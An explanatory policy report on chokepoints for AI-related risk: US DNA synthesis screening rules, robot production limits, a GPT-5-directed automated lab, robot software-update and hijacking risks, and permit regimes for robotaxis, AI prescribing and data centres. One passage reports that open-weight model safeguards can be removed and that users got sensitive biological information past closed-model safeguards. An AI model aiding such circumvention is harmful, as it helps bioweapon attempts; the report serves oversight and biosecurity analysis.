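NIST has the largest job. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening services and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

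| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal research funding | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
| Shortest order screened | 200 bases, until October 2026 | 50 bases |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Verification and testing by NIST |
| Laboratory DNA machines | Rules on their sale | Machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |

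The 200-base figure comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The change in the third row probably matters most, because IFP says tests of the earlier system found that some suppliers who claimed to screen did it poorly.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong motive to police their own staff. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027.

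*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story, reports American biosecurity researchers' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy and thinks it will make misuse harder, but finds some key wording vague. He objects that the rules exclude very short pieces of DNA and that one supplier can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere. The rules also cover only researchers with federal funding, but he hopes they will push companies to screen everyone, which would hinder a skilled person acting alone.

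Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover other ways of making a dangerous pathogen, such as altering existing DNA instead of ordering it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats screening as one layer of protection, alongside detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them and responding.

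Funding is a more immediate problem. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the funds. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. If NIST falls behind, suppliers will have no verified screening services to use, and the October 2027 date will have little effect.

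### Buyers without federal money

A company or individual who takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. Many suppliers serve customers with and without federal funding, and may find it simplest to screen everybody. A supplier whose customers all lack federal funding has little reason to screen. A future administration could also rewrite the policy.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further. NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of DNA machines selling to American or foreign customers, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year. The House bill dates only from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both bills will expire if they haven't passed when this Congress ends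 in early January 2027, so NTI is aiming for a new law early in the next Congress.

Support for mandatory DNA synthesis screening is unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, calls for compulsory screening of orders and of the equipment used to make DNA. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the signatories as biologists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. They include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for protein design. Large American synthesis companies also back a law for the whole market. They have an obvious commercial reason to, since they already pay for checks that some competitors skip.

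Britain and the European Union have also moved toward mandatory screening, but neither had a mandate in force as of IFP's account in June. The British government named compulsory screening a priority in 2025. The EU's Biotech Act mostly loosens regulation but includes screening as a central security measure. New Zealand has introduced legislation too.

IFP cites a British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimates that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely deliberate pandemics are and how many of them screening would stop, and nobody can measure either.

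*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that requirements for selling to the American market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. That incentive is weak for a supplier with few American customers. Zakaria and colleagues note that many providers in poorer countries have no screening rules to follow, mostly because their governments haven't considered the matter.

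### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA on demand and is often small enough for a laboratory bench. Its owner doesn't need to order DNA, so no supplier sees the sequence. If these machines became common and could make long pieces accurately, checks would have to happen at every laboratory that owned one, not just at a few hundred companies.

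The new American policy therefore requires synthesisers bought by federally funded laboratories to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. The machines can work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked. This is more like controlling how a chip runs than controlling where it goes, but it is easier to do for DNA because a synthesiser has to read the whole sequence before it can make anything. IFP says that modern cryptography can allow screening even on a machine with no internet connection.

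Gronvall objects that the policy covers only new machines. Many older ones are already in use, and the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back but doesn't require it. IFP thinks the number installed is still small, and that building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. Yet it knows of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

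### How many suppliers have to screen?

IFP's strategy sets four targets for 2030, which Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, repeated in November:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- A would-be attacker can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.
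- In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern.

An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so the 80% figure may seem too low. IFP replies that, besides blocking orders, screening scares some people off and leads to others being reported to the police. To estimate the effect, IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who may give up before ordering, choose a supplier that doesn't screen, get caught, or try again.

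A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows what it depends on. Suppose the attacker picks suppliers at random, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders where it exists, and each refusal has a 50% chance of ending the attempt because the attacker is arrested or gives up.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the first order fails | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
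|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 44% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

In this model, as in IFP's, patchy screening does little to stop an attacker. But in this one, screening the last fifth of suppliers also cuts the attacker's chances by more than half. If refusals had no consequences, the attacker would eventually get through at any level of coverage shown. IFP's confidence in 80% coverage therefore depends heavily on deterrence, including deterrence of people who never place an order because they fear an investigation. There is hardly any evidence on how such people behave.

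IFP's own evidence comes from car theft. When American cities adopted LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, thefts fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is limited, because in IFP's model, screening by 10% or 20% of DNA suppliers achieves almost nothing. The difference may be that car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up, while someone planning a biological attack needs to succeed only once.

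The goal of keeping attackers unsure which suppliers screen also conflicts with the new American policy. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, since attackers would learn which ones to avoid. The government intends to publish such a list because grantees have to know which suppliers they may use. A supplier's absence from the list will be a clue, though not proof, that it doesn't screen. A screening law that covered every supplier would remove the conflict, at least within the United States.

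### Does it matter which model the attacker used?

Supporters often say that DNA checks work whatever happens to AI models. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, describes obtaining synthetic DNA as the point where a digital idea becomes physical. A company can make the model on its own servers refuse dangerous questions, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Safeguards on closed models are also imperfect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite their safeguards. A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

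This is right about how the check works, and it is the best reason to invest in screening now. A supplier can still refuse an order for something a model has already designed, even though no company can recall an open-weight model after its release.

The check still depends on AI in other ways. Wittmann and colleagues created their disguised proteins with open-source programs, so screening tools have to keep up with the designs that freely available software can produce. Better models could also increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. If 28% of first orders get through, as in the 80% row above, then with ten times as many attempts, ten times as many orders would get through, even if screening is just as good. Restricting access to dangerous models would reduce the number of attempts, which DNA suppliers cannot do.

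Some routes to an attack do not involve a DNA supplier. IFP considers controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important, and would extend checks to the companies and automated laboratories that run biological experiments for customers.

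## Will robots and automated laboratories remove the physical gate?

Physical work is slow partly because people have to do it. If machines could assemble equipment and run experiments without people, AI would speed up the physical part of a project as well as the digital part. Robots can already do some of this work, but they are learning it more slowly than chatbots learned to write, and someone has to build each robot.

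### Why robots improve more slowly than chatbots

Chatbots learned from existing text. Van der Hoeven reports in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that, according to Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. There is no comparable collection of data on how hands move and how objects respond. Goldberg (2025) argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that conventional engineering can make up for the shortage.

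Companies create the missing data by having people steer robots remotely or by letting robots practise in simulation. Simulated practice can run thousands of times faster than real practice, but Scientific American notes that friction, soft materials and odd lighting can make a robot fail at a task it did well in simulation. Steering real robots avoids that problem but takes a lot of human time. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. That is harder to learn than dancing because a sock changes shape when the robot touches it, while the floor stays still.

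Robots also wear out and overheat. The G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down. At the American company Agility Robotics, a few humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps and started to push a cable loose. A developer can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in an hour, but can find a fault like this only by letting robots walk until it appears. Agility still keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from human workers, because a legged robot that loses power can fall on someone.

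### What robots can do

Robots are reliable when the task is simple and the surroundings stay the same. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), estimates from interviews with roboticists that the best warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. These robots handle thousands of kinds of objects, but they work in buildings designed around them.

Success rates fall quickly as the work gets more varied. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates of 45% for its own model and 37% for a rival on a shared test of 30 tasks on real robots, in which a single AI model had to handle every task set for a given type of robot. Physical Intelligence's robots had a 52% success rate on chores such as peeling an orange and using a key, even after training on each chore, and most took four to ten times as long as a person. The robot maker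 Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 12% for "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* attributes this figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, which is a simulation. The figure is still informative because a robot gets credit only for finishing a whole activity, and small error rates add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time.

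### How many robots there are

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million (International Federation of Robotics, *Press Releases*, 2026). Most of these robots repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on every car. Shipments of professional service robots rose 24% to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

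Humanoids are a tiny share of the total. In its first count, the federation found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data. Carmakers, among the most eager early customers, were trying out a few or a few dozen in each plant.

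Sales have since jumped, though estimates of the increase vary. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, up 432% (Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Definitions may explain part of the difference. The federation, for example, excludes consumer and military humanoids and doesn't require legs.

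Robot prices are no longer the main obstacle. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and four-legged robots start at about $1,600. But the purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of putting a robot to work, according to Understanding AI, since someone has to set it up, train it and repair it. Commercial plans are still cautious. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, and only if trials go well (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in California and may ship some to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

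### A laboratory that took its instructions from GPT-5

Laboratory machines avoid many of these difficulties because they handle plates and tubes of standard shapes and don't have to walk. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins without growing living cells. This method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and a long list of chemicals, and small changes in the recipe can have large effects.

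GPT-5 chose the recipes and designed the plates, which had 384 tiny wells each. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times alongside control samples. A checking program rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robotic arms and a track moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept the mixtures warm (usually for 20 hours), and measured how strongly they glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 interpreted the results and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes.

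People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, prepared the chemicals and loaded them. When early results varied too much between identical wells, they reformulated several ingredients so that the machines could dispense them accurately. They also bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had proposed, improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and ran the final tests by hand in larger tubes.

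The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698 from another research group, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of 480 plates had serious design errors. In one of them, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well received only two sugars. Another of the top recipes worked less well on other proteins, producing easily visible amounts of six out of 12.

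The experiment can't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement followed the third round, when GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the paper describing the previous record, but the staff introduced their better DNA and extract at the same time. Smith and colleagues also didn't test whether a human expert or a simpler search program would have done as well with the same machines.

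The laboratory clearly gained capacity. It didn't make the reaction faster, but it could run thousands of reactions at once, so each wait yielded far more information. That helps most with problems where many small tests can replace a few large ones, and would do little for a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years.

Automation could also help people who lack practical skill, since machines like these routinely perform tasks at which most beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed. But a customer would still have to get past the laboratory's operator, who receives every design as a file before any work begins. Ginkgo's program checked only whether a plate was physically possible, but an operator could add a safety check at the same point, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. A list of chemicals and volumes may reveal less about a customer's purpose than a DNA sequence does.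 OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work may have biosecurity implications.

### Robots that build robots

Robots could weaken physical gates much more if they could build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument and describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and robot-run factories make enough machinery to copy themselves about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

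The second stage matters most here. An economy today can't grow very fast by building more factories, because it would run out of people to work in them. If it could also build robots to do that work, each year's output could go into more robots and factories, and growth would compound.

The size of a robot fleet after a decade depends heavily on how fast it doubles. Suppose a country starts with 10,000 capable robots. If the fleet doubles every year, it reaches about 10 million in ten years. If it doubles every three years, it reaches only about 100,000. The two paths are harder to tell apart at first. After two years, the faster fleet has 40,000 robots and the slower one about 16,000.

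Robot production now doubles roughly every three years, averaged across humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). To estimate growth under full automation, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumed that robots did all the work with 2017 production methods, and calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Its output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

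Material shortages would limit growth less than one might expect. Binder finds that even much more expensive minerals would hardly slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double closer to every two years than every one.

Energy and factory time are more serious obstacles at the start, when there are few robots to do the building. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double. Even that looks fast, since a single American power plant takes nearly five years to connect and start up. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take less than a year.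 In their scenario, where demand for robots soars at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. That would be a huge industry, but its yearly output would still be small compared with a human workforce of more than three billion.

These estimates assume people run the factories. Robots that helped with construction could make growth faster than estimated, and wartime production shows that very fast growth is possible for a while. American tank output grew more than fourfold a year during the Second World War. But synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become a real industry, even with government funding.

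The most doubtful premise is that an AI able to do any remote job could also do physical work. Binder points out that people have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work if something competent controls them. But when researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University had a person steer a humanoid robot in 2025, its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, which better control won't fix. Arms bolted to a factory floor don't have this problem, and Binder expects many of the robots to look more like them.

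Slow robots also weaken the economic case. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of human speed and spent half its time cooling down, that would take about 11 months, before counting repairs. Investors might still accept that, but the robots would multiply more slowly. Any task that still needed people could also limit production, although Binder replies that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

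### Could overseers control robots through their parts?

If robots do become that useful, governments may want to control who gets them. The results of the six tests for a good chokepoint differ from machine to machine.

| Test | Humanoid robots | Small drones | Automated laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect it? | Large factories, yes; single robots, no | Rarely; a workshop is enough | Large commercial ones, yes |
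| Can its holder withhold it? | Yes | Yes, but many sellers | Yes; the operator can refuse a job |
| Can regulators count it? | In principle; current counts disagree | Only roughly | Yes, by job and sample |
| Do few suppliers provide it? | Mostly Chinese firms | No | So far |
| Is there no easy way round? | Other robots, or people | Many substitute parts | Skilled people can work by hand |
| Is the response window long enough? | Months, while factories go up | Often not | Yes, if the operator checks first |

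The scarcest parts of a humanoid are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025, and only if humanoid makers bought every one. Batteries and cameras are so plentiful that humanoids would hardly affect the market. Servo motors, which drive the joints, would start to limit production at around 4.5 million humanoids a year.

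Reducers are a much weaker chokepoint than ASML's lithography machines. Making them takes micrometre rather than nanometre precision and doesn't require a clean room. Chinese manufacturers are already taking business from the Japanese companies that led the field. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand soared.

Magnet production is more concentrated. Strong electric motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes around 90% of them. After China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk told investors that the resulting delay had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurance that the magnets weren't for military use.

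That request shows how hard it is to infer a part's purpose from the part itself. The same magnet can go into a care robot, a weapon or an electric car, and Binder notes that a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car. Restricting motors or gears would therefore mostly restrict ordinary manufacturing. China could also use robots as a chokepoint far more easily than the United States could. IFR figures show that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives China's share for the first half of 2026, and other counts put it above 90%.

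Cheap drones show how controls on dual-use (civilian and military) parts can fail. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025. Production of the small, camera-guided drones used in the war in Ukraine began in craft workshops and passed 2 million a year. Denain and Rivière expect that propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit production, but propellers are easy to make. Sanctions haven't kept better components out of military drones either. In 2022, Conflict Armament Research took apart Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and found that American companies had made most of the parts.

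Large industrial robots are harder to make in secret than drones, and their users depend on the manufacturer for spare parts. Controls on these robots could therefore work better than controls on drones, at least while few companies make good robots.

### One update can change every robot

Controls on parts or sales affect only new robots. Once a robot is in place, its software determines what it does, and the manufacturer can often change that software over the internet. A million household robots might take ten years to build but only one night to reprogram.

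Mechanical faults usually give some warning. Agility's cables came loose first in a few robots that had walked a long way, so engineers had time to find the cause. If each robot in a fleet of 100,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous mechanical fault on any given day, the owners can expect about ten a day, which repair crews could handle. But a bad software update could affect all 100,000 robots within an hour.

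Ordinary computers have already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and grounded flights around the world. Those computers stopped working, but a robot that gets a bad update may keep moving.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1. Someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then automatically infect other Unitree robots nearby. The attacker would not need to buy or install any robots, because the owners had already done so.

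Today's robot fleets can do only limited damage because most industrial robots work behind fences, humanoids are few, and the tens of millions of wheeled robots sold each year are mostly vacuum cleaners. The danger will grow as stronger robots work among people and more of them run the same AI model. Renting robots as a service, as GXO plans to do, could concentrate control further if the supplier manages the software for every customer. The supplier could then stop a dangerous fleet quickly, but anyone who broke into its systems could also stop the robots or make them do something else.

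Manufacturers can give themselves some time to respond by sending an update to 1% of robots and waiting before they send it to the rest. That should catch most accidental faults, but an attacker can write code that runs normally until a chosen date. Limits built into the hardware protect against both faults and attacks. A robot with weak motors can't hit anyone very hard whatever its software does, and a stop button that cuts the power works even if the software has failed, provided the robot won't fall on someone when it loses power. The robot maker 1X has designed its household humanoid to be light and flexible for this reason, though it still excludes families with young children from its trials.

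## What can permits control?

Some activities are slow only because they need approval. A modern robotaxi can drive without a human driver, but in California its owner needs a permit first. An official can close a legal gate like this in an afternoon, and a legislature can remove it, whereas no vote can remove a material gate such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. But a legal gate stops only people who obey the law or get caught.

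### Driverless cars in California

California permits autonomous vehicles in three stages. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver on board, then without one, and finally applies to deploy them for the public. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules, which it describes as a comprehensive update (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and makers of heavy ones 500,000 (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

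The mileage requirement offers little assurance by itself. American driving causes roughly one death every 80 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would expose only a very dangerous car. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now drives 50,000 miles in California every three or four hours. The safety case and what officials learn after they grant the permit matter more. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice that the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

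The DMV has shown that it will suspend a company's permits. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said one reason was that Cruise had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The suspension took effect immediately, but officials had relied on Cruise to tell them what its car had done.

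In November 2026 the DMV took a narrower step against Waymo, banning its cars from freeways starting on the 11th. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so the DMV acted on a pattern of mistakes before anyone was hurt there.

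The order covered only California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists the other markets as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California that year. The first lasted more than two months and ended in late July.

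Waymo had its busiest month so far in California shortly before the freeway ban. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to count 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 per million in the second. The state counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers seldom report minor collisions, so these figures don't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

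In a 2025 comparison, Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers on similar roads. Serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the advantage looks large. However, the comparison covered ordinary streets, while the DMV's complaint was about construction zones on freeways. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly, so it makes sense that the DMV restricted the permit instead of cancelling it.

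### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

Utah uses permits to relax existing rules, such as the state law that normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's AI office can agree to do this for one named company, but only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months at first, and the state may end it at any time for any reason.

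In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that its AI would issue first-time prescriptions for acne under such an agreement. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages:

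1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the AI referred to a person.

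*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state's account supports the weekly reviews and monthly sample.

To move up a stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. If a patient suffers a serious reaction, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

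These tests tie the permit closely to evidence, but the evidence is limited. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, by the usual 95% standard. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which doctors have prescribed for decades, but it would be weak support for a riskier drug. Agreement with doctors also doesn't prove that patients get better.

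An earlier pilot caused more argument. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more.

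The pilot continued under tighter terms. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 renewals under doctors' review before the AI could act alone, and now has to complete 250 for each group of drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list. In the first five months, doctors agreed with the AI in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

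In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, says the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the legal limits on who does what in medicine. That flexibility let Utah start quickly, but one of the office's three official aims is to foster innovation, which gives it a reason to approve pilots. A board that can object in public is a useful check on the office. Utah also can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

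### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they favoured restrictions in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. One place in Wisconsin will now hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

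Voters objected to data centres' use of water, electricity and land, and to the noise from their cooling systems and generators. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also lists air pollution and rising utility bills, and reports that 77% of voters opposed data-centre development. These objections are about living near a data centre, and would apply equally whether it ran AI or streamed films.

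The limits can still affect AI. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 25-megawatt site could run roughly 18,000 of them. That is fewer than developers typically use to train a leading model, but more than 20 times the roughly 760 at which November's US export rule starts to restrict what a Chinese company can rent.

Large sites are hard to hide. Satellites can see them, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes. Its developer needs land, a building permit and a contract with the power company, and often asks for tax relief. Each of these creates records, and some require public hearings, so an overseer can learn of a site long before any chips arrive. Developers sometimes apply through obscure subsidiaries and ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which can conceal who will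 use the building but not its existence.

A data centre that wins a vote still needs electricity, and the power company has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, somebody has to pay for new ones and wait for the equipment. The wait for a large transformer alone is about two and a half years. Grid connection therefore limits how fast data centres can grow, even where residents welcome them. An operator can avoid this limit by generating power on site, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis in 2024. Pollution from the turbines helped start the protests that Mahoney describes.

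A local refusal limits how much computing power a company can build in one place, but the company can still try the next county. The 41 local ballot measures on data centers covered 38 places, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026), while the United States has more than 38,000 counties, cities and towns. Statewide pauses would be harder to avoid. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for them, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

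Local votes also don't control what the chips do. A town can approve or refuse the building, but once it opens, the operator can switch the same chips from recommending films to training a model without asking anyone. A 25-megawatt limit might make oversight harder if companies respond by building many smaller sites that inspectors have to find and visit.

### How the three compare

| | Driverless cars in California | AI prescribing in Utah | Local votes on data centres |
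|---|---|---|---|
| Does approval depend on evidence of risk? | Yes: test miles, a safety case and incidents | Yes: agreement with doctors and side effects | Only local effects, such as noise and power use |
| Can officials withdraw it? | Yes, at once, in full or in part | Yes, at any time | Rarely, once the building is up |
| Does it reach people who never apply? | Mostly; an empty driver's seat is easy to see | Yes for the drugs, no for advice | Only within the town |

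The last row matters most for dangerous uses of AI, because somebody planning harm won't apply for a permit. Utah's rule also reaches people who don't apply, because patients need a pharmacist to get the drug. A general-purpose chatbot can recommend a cream to anyone, but a pharmacist won't dispense a prescription drug on its recommendation. California's rule works because driverless cars use public roads, where police can stop them. Both rules rely on something physical at the point of enforcement. A permit to run software on one's own computer would have no such physical check, and a government that reviews new AI models before release sees only the models that developers submit.

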